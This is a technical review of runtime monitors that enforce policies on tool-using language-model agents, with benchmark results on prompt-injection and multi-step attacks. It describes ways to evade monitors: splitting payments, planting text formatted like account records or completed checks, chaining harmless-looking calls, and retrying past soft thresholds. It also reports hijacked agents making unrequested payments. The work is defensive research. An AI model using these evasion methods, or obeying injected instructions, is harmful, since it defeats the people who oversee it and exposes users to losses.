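Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for a monitor. It works in four passes:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list, such as "the recipient is unknown", and to the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times.
3. A program checks each proposed rule, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
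4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The monitor then applies the rules without a language model. A rule either forbids a call while a condition holds or requires the condition to hold before the call. If the monitor doesn't know whether the condition holds, a requirement blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, so the compiler generally writes confirmation rules as requirements. The monitor takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an injected claim that the user has approved a transfer has no effect.

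The third pass matters because the model's rules often can't work as written. The retail policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. With that rule in force, no conversation could get anywhere. If $T$ is the set of tools a rule guards and $E$ is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, NOMOS repairs the rule by replacing $T$ with

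$$T \setminus E$$

Other proposed rules required a customer's confirmation before a harmless lookup, or depended on an argument the tool does not have. NOMOS finds all these faults by comparing names in the rule with names in the tools' descriptions. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 proposed retail rules. After it merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

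These checks look for deadlocks in one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that each block the tool the other one needs. They also can't establish that a rule means the same as the policy sentence it was compiled from. One telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying old runs of an agent without a monitor. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This kind of replay finds rules that are too strict but not rules that are too weak, because those refuse nothing.

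On τ²-bench, the compiled rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, measured by a separate set of hand-written rules. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before and completed at least as many tasks. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

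### The split payment and the calendar event

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas of work. The banking policy became three rules. The agent may pay only recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history, set only a password the user supplied, and make only changes the user requested.

With these rules, the share of successful attacks on the banking tasks fell from 46.5% to zero. The agent completed 70.8% of attack-free tasks, compared with 79.2% without a monitor. With only 16 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had revised the policy once after looking at attack-free runs, so the 70.8% is probably slightly too high.

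One attack tries to make the agent send $30,000 to the attacker in three payments of $10,000. The monitor refused the first payment because the recipient was unknown. No rule in the set adds up amounts, so this was not a defence against splitting. When the researchers ran the agent on a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, it sent four payments of $10,000 to payees already in the history, although the user had only asked a question. The monitor allowed all four. The rule against unrequested changes did not stop them because it counts any payment to a known payee as requested. A budget would have limited the loss, but neither the policy nor the list of conditions included one.

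In the travel tasks, one compiled rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. The clause allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the rule checked only whether the user had requested some change. The user had asked for an email, which counted as a change, so the monitor allowed the agent to follow an injected instruction to add a hotel booking to the calendar. Another compilation of the same page produced a stricter rule that would have refused the event. An operator therefore has to compare the rules with their clauses again after every compilation. This is easier because there are few rules and each comes with its original sentence.

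Rules that suit one kind of work can also prevent the agent from completing most tasks in another. In the Slack tasks, the agent often has to message a channel or open a link that it found by reading, but the policy permits only targets that the user named. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of attack-free tasks, down from 90.5%.

### Writing rules for each request

A policy for all tasks has to permit everything that some task might need. Rules written for a single request can be much narrower. If the user asks for one refund, the limit can be one payment.

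The Sapien generator is a language model that receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It drafts a policy and then checks the draft against a list of common mistakes. Text in an email or on a web page can't influence the policy, because the generator finishes before the agent reads anything. The user doesn't review the policy, so its quality depends on how well the model translates the request.

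Some requests don't contain the task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a certain web address. Any tool might be necessary, so a policy written beforehand would have to permit all of them. Sapien leaves a gap instead:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

At first the agent may only fetch the page. The function `gen_todo` then puts the page's text into an instruction. The generator writes a policy for that instruction, and Sapien inserts the policy into the gap. If the list includes forwarding an invoice to accounting and emailing Alice a summary, the new policy permits one forwarded email and one new email, each with a fixed recipient.

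Here the page's text reaches the generator. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user has delegated the task to the page, which in effect makes its text part of the request. That is reasonable for the user's own list, but anyone who can edit the list can add a payment to it. When Tiffany and colleagues estimate which attacks Sapien would stop, they count an attack as successful if its text can reach the generator this way. A company's cap on payments should therefore stay in force whatever the generated policy permits.

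The generator's mistakes mostly come from writing rules for data it has not read. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". Other policies left out a lookup tool that the agent needed. Some policies were too loose, such as one that limited which scheduled payment the agent could edit but let it change the recipient to anyone. A vague request also leads to a loose policy. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two people named Bob have written, the policy permits a reply to either.

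Across four models, Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent without a policy. Refusals were rare in these short tasks but hard to recover from. The agent found a permitted alternative after only 17 of 54 refused calls, because the refused call was usually the task's main action and had no substitute. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. Writing the policy is slow, taking an average of 148 of the 679 seconds per Toolathlon task and about two thirds of the running time on AgentDojo.

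*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler format. A language model extracts three kinds of limit from the request: permitted values for an argument, a maximum per call, and a maximum across all calls. For example, "Email the report to alice@example.org, using at most two messages" restricts the recipient to that address and the number of emails to two. The model extracts only limits the user stated, so a request to "refund the person who sent me money last week" would give no limit on the number of payments, whereas a Sapien policy can include an inferred limit.

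Du and colleagues added RATION's controls one at a time, which separates the effect of budgets from that of checks on single calls. On AgentDyn, limits on single calls reduced the share of successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%, and budgets taken from the request reduced it further to 9.1%. On telecom tasks from another benchmark, DTap, the budgets reduced it only from 17.2% to 14.7%. The benefit evidently depends on how often users state a number and how often attacks need to exceed it.

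RATION has a weak point when it fails to extract limits from the request. If the model's output is invalid and a retry doesn't fix it, the task runs with only the general limits for that type of task. For an agent that can move money, it would be safer to ask the user to restate the request.

### Learning the permitted sequences from normal runs

Records of earlier runs show how an agent usually works, which policies and requests do not describe. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a monitor that compiles calls from verified normal runs into a finite automaton. The automaton contains the sequences of tools that occurred, the context of each call, and bounds on the arguments. At run time, the monitor checks whether the proposed call is a permitted next step, which adds 2.2 milliseconds.

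For the refund agent, such an automaton would include the sequence of identity check, return lookup and refund, without anyone writing an ordering rule. It would also include any bad practice in the records. If the agent had regularly paid before the return arrived and nobody had noticed, the monitor would treat early payment as normal. The people who verify the runs therefore decide what the monitor allows, perhaps without realising it.

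Dang tested the monitor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in different lines of work. In three structured workflows, where the agent follows much the same steps each time, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.8% for a scanner that judges each call separately. The rate across all five scenarios was 5.6%, so the monitor did worse where the work varied more. The monitor's false denials made 2.0% of normal tasks fail.

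In another test, a program spliced together 1,000 call sequences meant to steal data. Only 14 of them followed a path in the automaton, and the checks on text arguments stopped all 14. This is weak evidence, because with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 23%. When the bounds on arguments were out of date, attackers got past them in 18% of attempts by replacing words with synonyms. Dang concludes that exact lists of permitted values are the last line of defence for sensitive arguments. The learned automaton limits the order of calls, but the shop still needs a field rule for the account that receives the money.

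### Estimating budgets from normal runs

A budget can also come from past runs. RATION sorts earlier requests into categories, such as account review or payments, and records how many tool calls, state-changing calls and model tokens each run used. It sets the threshold for each quantity at the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of the runs stayed within.

For a category with fewer than 20 runs, the threshold is the highest recorded value instead, which can be a poor estimate. If a category has five recorded runs and the next honest task is of the same kind, any of the six is equally likely to have the largest value, so the new task has up to a one-in-six chance of exceeding the threshold. With 19 runs, the chance is at most one in 20.

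In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the cost of running the model, to stop attacks that make an agent waste paid tokens, for example by returning huge results or endless errors. Trusted software called the Host divides a task into fixed steps and gives each step a token budget based on consumption in benign runs and the size of the step's first request. The agent can replan within a step, but retrying does not renew the step's budget. If the budget runs out, the Host may continue the step with tokens from a recovery pool, which is shared by all steps and does not refill during the task.

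This design depends on the operator controlling the Host, an accurate token meter, and a way to check in the business's own records that a step is complete. It can interrupt a legitimate step that needs more than usual, and Chen and colleagues don't guarantee that the recovery will succeed.

A token budget is a poor substitute for a limit on actions, since a $10,000 transfer may take fewer tokens than a summary of an email. *Bounded Autonomy* treats limits on tool calls as a separate setting, but its rule against renewal is just as useful for payments. If the refund agent received a fresh allowance whenever it restarted, an attacker could raise the limit by causing errors that make it restart.

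### Tight limits and false denials

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of honest tasks need at most 4 writes (state-changing calls), 99% need at most 9, and each write can move up to $100.

| | Cap of 4 | Cap of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tasks stopped, per 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Writes available in a hijacked task | 4 | 9 |
| Most an attacker can take from one task | $400 | $900 |

The lower cap stops another 40 honest tasks per 1,000 and saves up to $500 in each hijacked one. Let $h$ be the share of tasks that an attacker hijacks, $d$ the damage per write, and $c$ the cost of stopping an honest task. If attackers use every write they can, the lower cap is worth it when

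$$5hd > 0.04\,(1-h)\,c$$

If one task in 1,000 is hijacked, at $100 per write, this holds only if stopping an honest task costs less than about $12.50. If one in 100 is hijacked, the figure rises to about $126. The right cap therefore depends heavily on how common attacks are, which most operators don't know.

Stopping a task can cause more trouble than it seems. If an agent has to pay six suppliers and reaches the cap after four, somebody has to work out which two are still waiting. The operator can instead have a person approve the extra writes, which would require 50 reviews per 1,000 honest tasks with the lower cap and 10 with the higher one.

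RATION's tests provide some measured data. On AgentDyn, adding the thresholds from past runs to the other controls reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, while the share of attack-free tasks that the agent completed fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. On the telecom tasks, the thresholds left the attack rate at 6.4%. Du and colleagues also moved the cut-off:

| AgentDyn, threshold set at | Successful attacks | Attack-free tasks completed |
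|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 1.1% | 66.7% |
| 95th percentile | 1.4% | 63.3% |
| Highest recorded value | 1.0% | 61.7% |

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks as the cut-off rose. They should have completed more if tight thresholds caused many false denials, but the margin of error for such figures is about 12 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. RATION's other controls had already stopped most attacks, so changing the cut-off could make little difference.

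RATION's thresholds are also soft. When a call would exceed one, the monitor returns the call to the agent with a prompt to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 4 writes becomes 6, then 9, then 13.5. An agent with a large legitimate task loses only a little time. Such a threshold can interrupt an attack but doesn't cap the damage, because a hijacked agent that keeps trying can make 40 writes after six interruptions.

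The shop can use both kinds of limit. A soft threshold based on past runs can flag an unusual task early, when a false alarm does little harm. The shop should base the hard cap on how much it can afford to lose, which records of normal runs don't show.

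## Attack classes and test results

A cap on spending, a required sequence and a check for repeats each stop a different kind of misuse. The table compares them with field rules on seven classes of attack, assuming every call passes through the monitor and each rule is correct. "Blocked" means the monitor refuses the harmful call, "bounded" means some harm gets through up to a limit, and "missed" means the rule makes no difference.

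| Attack class | Field rule | Budget | Ordering rule | Repeat check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Blocked, if someone knows the right targets beforehand | Bounded, because the total caps the loss | Blocked, if the target must match an earlier lookup | Missed, because the first call does the harm |
| Flooding with many calls | Missed, because each call is acceptable | Bounded by the cap on the count | Missed, because one completed check can admit many calls | Missed, because the calls can differ |
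| Splitting a large action into small ones | Missed, because each part is small enough | Bounded, because the parts share one total | Missed, because one completed check can admit every part | Missed, because the parts can differ |
| Acting before a required step | Missed, because the same call is right later | Bounded, because the cap covers early payments too | Blocked, because the step is not in the trace | Missed, because the first call is the early one |
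| Reading private data and sending it out | Blocked, if the list admits no outside recipient | Missed, because one message is enough | Blocked, if the rule forbids sending after a private read | Missed, because one message is enough |
| Repeating an authorised action | Missed, because both calls have the same fields | Bounded, because repeats use up the total | Missed, because the required steps have still happened | Blocked, if the service honours the key |
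| Harmful content in a permitted call | Missed, because the harm lies in what the text means | Bounded, because fewer such calls go out | Missed, because the call comes at the right point | Missed, because the first call does the harm |

Budgets limit the harm in six of the seven rows, but they are more useful in some than in others. A limit of $250 a day keeps the loss from early refunds small, but a limit of five emails does little good if one of them contains a false medical instruction. Budgets count as missing leaks, as in Dongol's Budget Race.

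The ordering rule against leaks also blocks legitimate actions. In Progent's Slack example, a ban on sending anything after a private read would have stopped both the injected email and the summary that the user wanted.

### Where the attacks come from

AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments, each with 11 to 28 tools. Its attacks are prompt injections. Toolathlon's 108 tasks are longer and use 32 applications with more than 600 tools, but it includes no attacks, so researchers testing a monitor on it have to write their own.

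In a third test set, *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is the user. The set contains 483 chains of two to six calls, in which every call except the last is meant to look harmless by itself. One language model planned each chain, another ran it in a simulated environment and repaired calls that failed, and a third wrote the user's messages. In one chain, the user asks the agent to compress an important document, delete the original as a duplicate, and then clear out all compressed files, which destroys the only copy.

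The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents, including one that ran on GPT-4.1. The setting favours the attacker, who knows the tools and data beforehand and gets up to three attempts at the last step. The agent also receives a prepared conversation in which it seems to have already made the earlier calls, instead of making them itself. Li and colleagues tried a prompt that told the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each call. It cut the success rate by up to 28.8 percentage points on the first attempt, but much of this protection disappeared as the attacker adapted.

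These chains are a weaker test of trace rules than they seem, because the last call may look dangerous on its own. In the example, a field rule against deleting files in bulk would save the document.

### Payments to the wrong account

Field rules do well against wrong targets. The largest test used attempts from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which participants tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its policy. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 of these attempts against 14 models, with and without a check on each transfer. Uchibeke works for APort, the company behind the check.

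Three of the contest's levels permitted payments to some recipients but not others. On these levels, agents without the check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 evaluations, and agents with it did so in none of 69,297. The second result follows from the design, since the check refuses every transfer to an unlisted recipient. The reasons for the 187 refusals are more informative:

| Reason for refusal | Calls |
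|---|---|
| Recipient not on the list | 148 |
| Invalid amount | 17 |
| Over a limit | 13 |
| Missing audit code | 9 |

The list of recipients caused most of the refusals. Limits caused only 13, and the published count doesn't separate limits on single payments from daily limits.

Even with the check, 25,370 evaluations included a successful payment to a permitted recipient. All of these evaluations began with an attack, but Uchibeke did not judge whether the payments were legitimate. The test therefore can't show how often an attacker tricked the agent into paying an approved account too early or for no good reason. It also included no ordinary tasks, so it doesn't measure the rate of false denials.

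The 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 contest sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. Most of the payments came from replaying a few successful ideas many times.

### What a policy permits a hijacked agent to do

Most tests plant an injection and count how often the agent carries it out. A low count can mean that the monitor refused the call or that the model ignored the injection. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by checking whether a policy permits any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

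They check each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal in up to four steps:

1. If the goal needs a tool that the policy never permits, the policy rules the attack out.
2. If the policy permits the attack sequence that comes with AgentDojo, the attack succeeds.
3. A language model receives the policy and the goal and searches for a permitted sequence that achieves it. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
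4. The researchers decide the remaining cases by hand.

They trust only the policy generator, and only while it works from text that the attacker can't have influenced.

| Attacks | Model | Ruled out by a tool allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
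| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

On a random sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks with 40 attacks, Sapien ruled out 62.5% to 85.0% of the attacks across the four models, and the allowlist ruled out 22.5% to 35.0%.

The results on the two benchmarks differ so much because the researchers chose the attackers' goals differently. On AgentDojo, they paired every task with every attacker's goal from the same environment. Many of these goals need a tool that the task doesn't, so a list of allowed tools is enough to stop them. On Toolathlon, they wrote one or two goals for each task, aimed at the tools and files the task uses. This test is harder and probably more realistic, since an attacker who knows the task would choose such a goal.

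Neither benchmark shows how much of Sapien's advantage comes from memory. The allowlist in this comparison contains only tool names, so it either permits `send_email` to anyone or forbids it altogether, whereas a Sapien policy can fix the recipient. Progent could enforce that condition too, because it is a field rule. Sapien also had a second pass to correct its draft, while the allowlist came from a single attempt. Isolating the effect of memory would have required a baseline that lists permitted argument values as well as tools.

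### Approvals that the recordings lack

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested temporal rules without running an agent. They fed recorded runs from existing benchmarks to MonPoly, a program that checks traces against temporal formulas. The results show which runs a monitor would have flagged, but not how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

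They wrote five rules, which cover deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. All five have the same form:

$$\Box\big(\text{risky}(a) \Rightarrow \Diamond^-\,\text{approved}(a)\big)$$

In words, the agent may take a risky action only if someone approved it earlier.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
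| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

A monitor that interrupts almost three in ten honest runs would be hard to use. The cause lies mainly in the recordings. On AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no opportunity to approve anything. Since $\text{approved}(a)$ is never true, the formula reduces to

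$$\Box\,\neg\text{risky}(a)$$

which forbids every risky action. This is a field rule that looks only at the tool's name, so the AgentDojo figures measure a field rule written in temporal logic. Honest banking tasks move money just as attacks do, and on those tasks the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

The chains in STAC include several user messages, but Kekatos and colleagues found an approval before the harmful step in only three of the 483. The 136 chains that the rules missed ended in actions outside the five groups, such as calendar changes and edits to spam filters.

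Recordings can contain approvals if the benchmark lets the user reply. τ-bench's policies require the agent to ask before changing anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs had an approval before the change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate.

None of the study's three sets of attack recordings includes times, so they cannot be used to test a sliding budget or a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to test such rules. In one, MonPoly flagged the third command to a device within six hours and raised no alarm when the commands were further apart. This shows that MonPoly can evaluate the rule, but not how often the rule would catch a real attack.

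### Rules that trust the wrong text

Kekatos and colleagues also tried a rule that does use the history in AgentDojo's recordings. It permits a transfer only if the payee has already appeared in the account's records:

$$\Box\big(\text{transfer}(p) \Rightarrow \Diamond^-\,\text{known}(p)\big)$$

On GPT-4o's banking runs, the payee rule flagged 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for a rule that flags every transfer, but it also detected fewer successful attacks (70.0% compared with 79.2%). This comparison included only 25 harmless runs. Across all the recorded models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients also reduced false alarms, though by less.

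The rule behind this gain could be bypassed because it counted a payee as known if the name appeared anywhere in text formatted like an account record, even text written by an attacker. When the researchers planted one such line in each flagged run, 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the email runs were no longer flagged. They then changed the rule to accept a name only from the result of a lookup that the agent had requested. After the change, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The new rule still fails if the attacker controls the service that answers the lookup or can put a false record in its database.

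On harmless runs the two versions gave identical results, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the flaw.

Contestants in APort Vault used a comparable trick on the models themselves. In 103 attempts, they included text that looked like a completed check of the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed whole conversations at that level, agents made 113 forbidden payments, and these attempts caused 111 of them. The transfer check stopped all of them because it compared the account with the list and ignored the conversation.

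### Comparing monitors with and without memory

A fair comparison would run the same attacks against field rules alone, and then against those rules with trace rules added. Du and colleagues did roughly this when they added RATION's budgets to its limits on single calls.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for attacks that unfold over several turns. Its monitor, also called NEXUS, checks the calls an agent plans to make in each turn. One version evaluates each turn separately. The other keeps a record across the session of which data the agent has exposed, which permissions it has gathered, how many unsafe attempts it has made, and how much it has spent.

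The researchers wrote 120 sessions for the test:

| Type of session | Number |
|---|---|
| Data from an earlier step leaves the system | 35 |
| The agent gathers more and more permissions | 20 |
| The agent collects sensitive data a little at a time | 20 |
| The agent keeps making unsafe attempts | 20 |
| Legitimate work over several turns | 25 |

Without memory, NEXUS caught the critical turn in none of the 95 unsafe sessions. With memory, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in the 25 legitimate ones. Only the memory changed, so the comparison isolates its effect. But the same people wrote the sessions and chose the four facts stored in memory, and the jump from 0 to 95 suggests that the sessions fit those facts closely. Zero false alarms in 25 sessions is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 14%. NEXUS uses the stored facts in its rules for requesting confirmation,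 so the user may still approve the harmful turn.

For ordering rules and checks on a service's data, the most detailed counts come from Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*. Their monitor uses policies written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and they prove that its decisions match the meaning of its temporal formulas. They ran five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software that connected it to the benchmark:

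| Reason | Calls | What the monitor needs for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure, such as another customer's order or a missing confirmation | 572 | The service's data or a record of confirmations |
| Invalid call, such as an unknown tool or a malformed argument | 551 | The call alone |
| Missing earlier step, or a second use of a single-use action | 411 | The trace |
| Action that the policy prohibits, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 | Usually the service's data |
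| Wrong current state, such as returning an order before its delivery | 157 | The service's data |

Some calls failed for more than one reason, so the rows add up to more than the total. A monitor with only field rules could have refused the invalid calls, but few of the others.

Because a refused call would not always have done harm, Sankar and colleagues also examined 1,390 runs without a monitor. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that had taken effect. This count is a minimum because they could not check afterwards whether the customer had given consent. Of the 33 calls, 17 lacked an earlier step or repeated a single-use action, 14 conflicted with the current state, and three broke a prohibition (one call counts twice). The runs also contained 312 invalid calls, but none of them changed anything. On this benchmark, therefore, a field rule would have missed almost all the harmful calls.

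They also ran Progent on the same tasks. This is the closest of these tests to a contest between field rules and trace rules:

| Monitor | Runs in which a forbidden call took effect |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Progent | 2.6% |
| LeanGuard | 0.0% |

The difference between Progent and no monitor could be due to chance. Under Progent, 41 forbidden calls took effect, of which 23 broke a rule about earlier steps and 13 broke a rule about the current state. One would expect field rules to miss such calls. However, LeanGuard's own policy determined which calls counted as forbidden, so its count of zero follows from its design, and Progent had different rules to enforce. The test also compares whole systems, so it doesn't show what trace rules would add to Progent's policies.

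Two of LeanGuard's rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy. One of them let an agent modify each order only once. These two rules alone accounted for 164 of the refusals, which are false denials by the benchmark's standard.

The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a monitor and 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without an explanation. When LeanGuard named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference from the unmonitored rate could be due to chance. With the hint, agents met the missing requirement and then carried out the action in 48 cases, compared with 34 after refusals without an explanation.

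### Harm in what the agent writes

The attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out fall into three groups:

| Why the policy permitted the attack | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| The harm depends on meaning | 82.1% | 84% |
| The policy was looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left reading tools unrestricted | 16.1% | none |

In one Toolathlon task, the agent plans a student's walking route across a campus and saves it to a file. The attacker wants the route to go through dangerous construction zones. The agent writes the file once, at the right time and under the right name, so no rule in the first table stops the attack. In another task, the agent compiles feedback on job candidates, and the attacker wants a rejection changed to a strong recommendation to hire.

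The first row may be too pessimistic because it also counts cases in which the user told the agent to follow instructions from a source that an attacker could edit. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal, which was to make the agent output a certain sentence and required no tool call.

Hossain and colleagues found the same limit when they tested NEXUS on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs 176 harmful requests with 176 harmless ones that often use the same tools. They gave NEXUS the list of tools for each request but not the request's wording. NEXUS flagged 70.5% of the harmful requests, but only about half of the requests it flagged were harmful. This means it also flagged roughly 120 of the harmless requests, so it did little better than guessing.

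Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with the agents allowed to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks in the user's own messages and from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks hidden in tool results. But the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 12.5% instead of 53.1%, because many of those tasks require changes. They completed as many as before only in telecom, where tasks rarely require changes.

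Even under this policy, 289 attacks succeeded. LeanGuard permitted no state-changing call in any of them. The harm was in the agents' answers, such as a wrong bill amount, a request for passport details under a false pretext, or a manipulated diagnosis.

### Classes that lack outside attacks

The evidence is strongest for actions on the wrong target and for sending private data to outsiders, because AgentDojo and the APort contest supply attacks that the monitor's developers did not write. Tests for acting before a required step also use tasks written by others, mostly from τ-bench and its successor. These tests mainly catch agents' own mistakes, though Dang's learned automaton was also tested against attacks from Agent Security Bench.

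The evidence is weaker for the other attack classes that trace rules should stop. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested budgets against flooding and splitting in their own simulation. RATION's budgets reduced attacks on an outside benchmark, but the published rates don't separate floods or split payments from other attacks. For repeated authorised actions, CapLease's main tests and ACRFence's demonstration of duplicate transfers both used cases the researchers built themselves. The 212 attacks on Toolathlon, the 95 unsafe sessions for NEXUS and the logs for timed rules also came from the people testing each monitor.

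Someone who writes both the rule and the attack knows which form the attack will take. An outside attacker can vary the amounts, spread the calls over several sessions or use another tool with the same effect. AgentDojo contains a split payment, but NOMOS stopped it because of the recipient, not the total.
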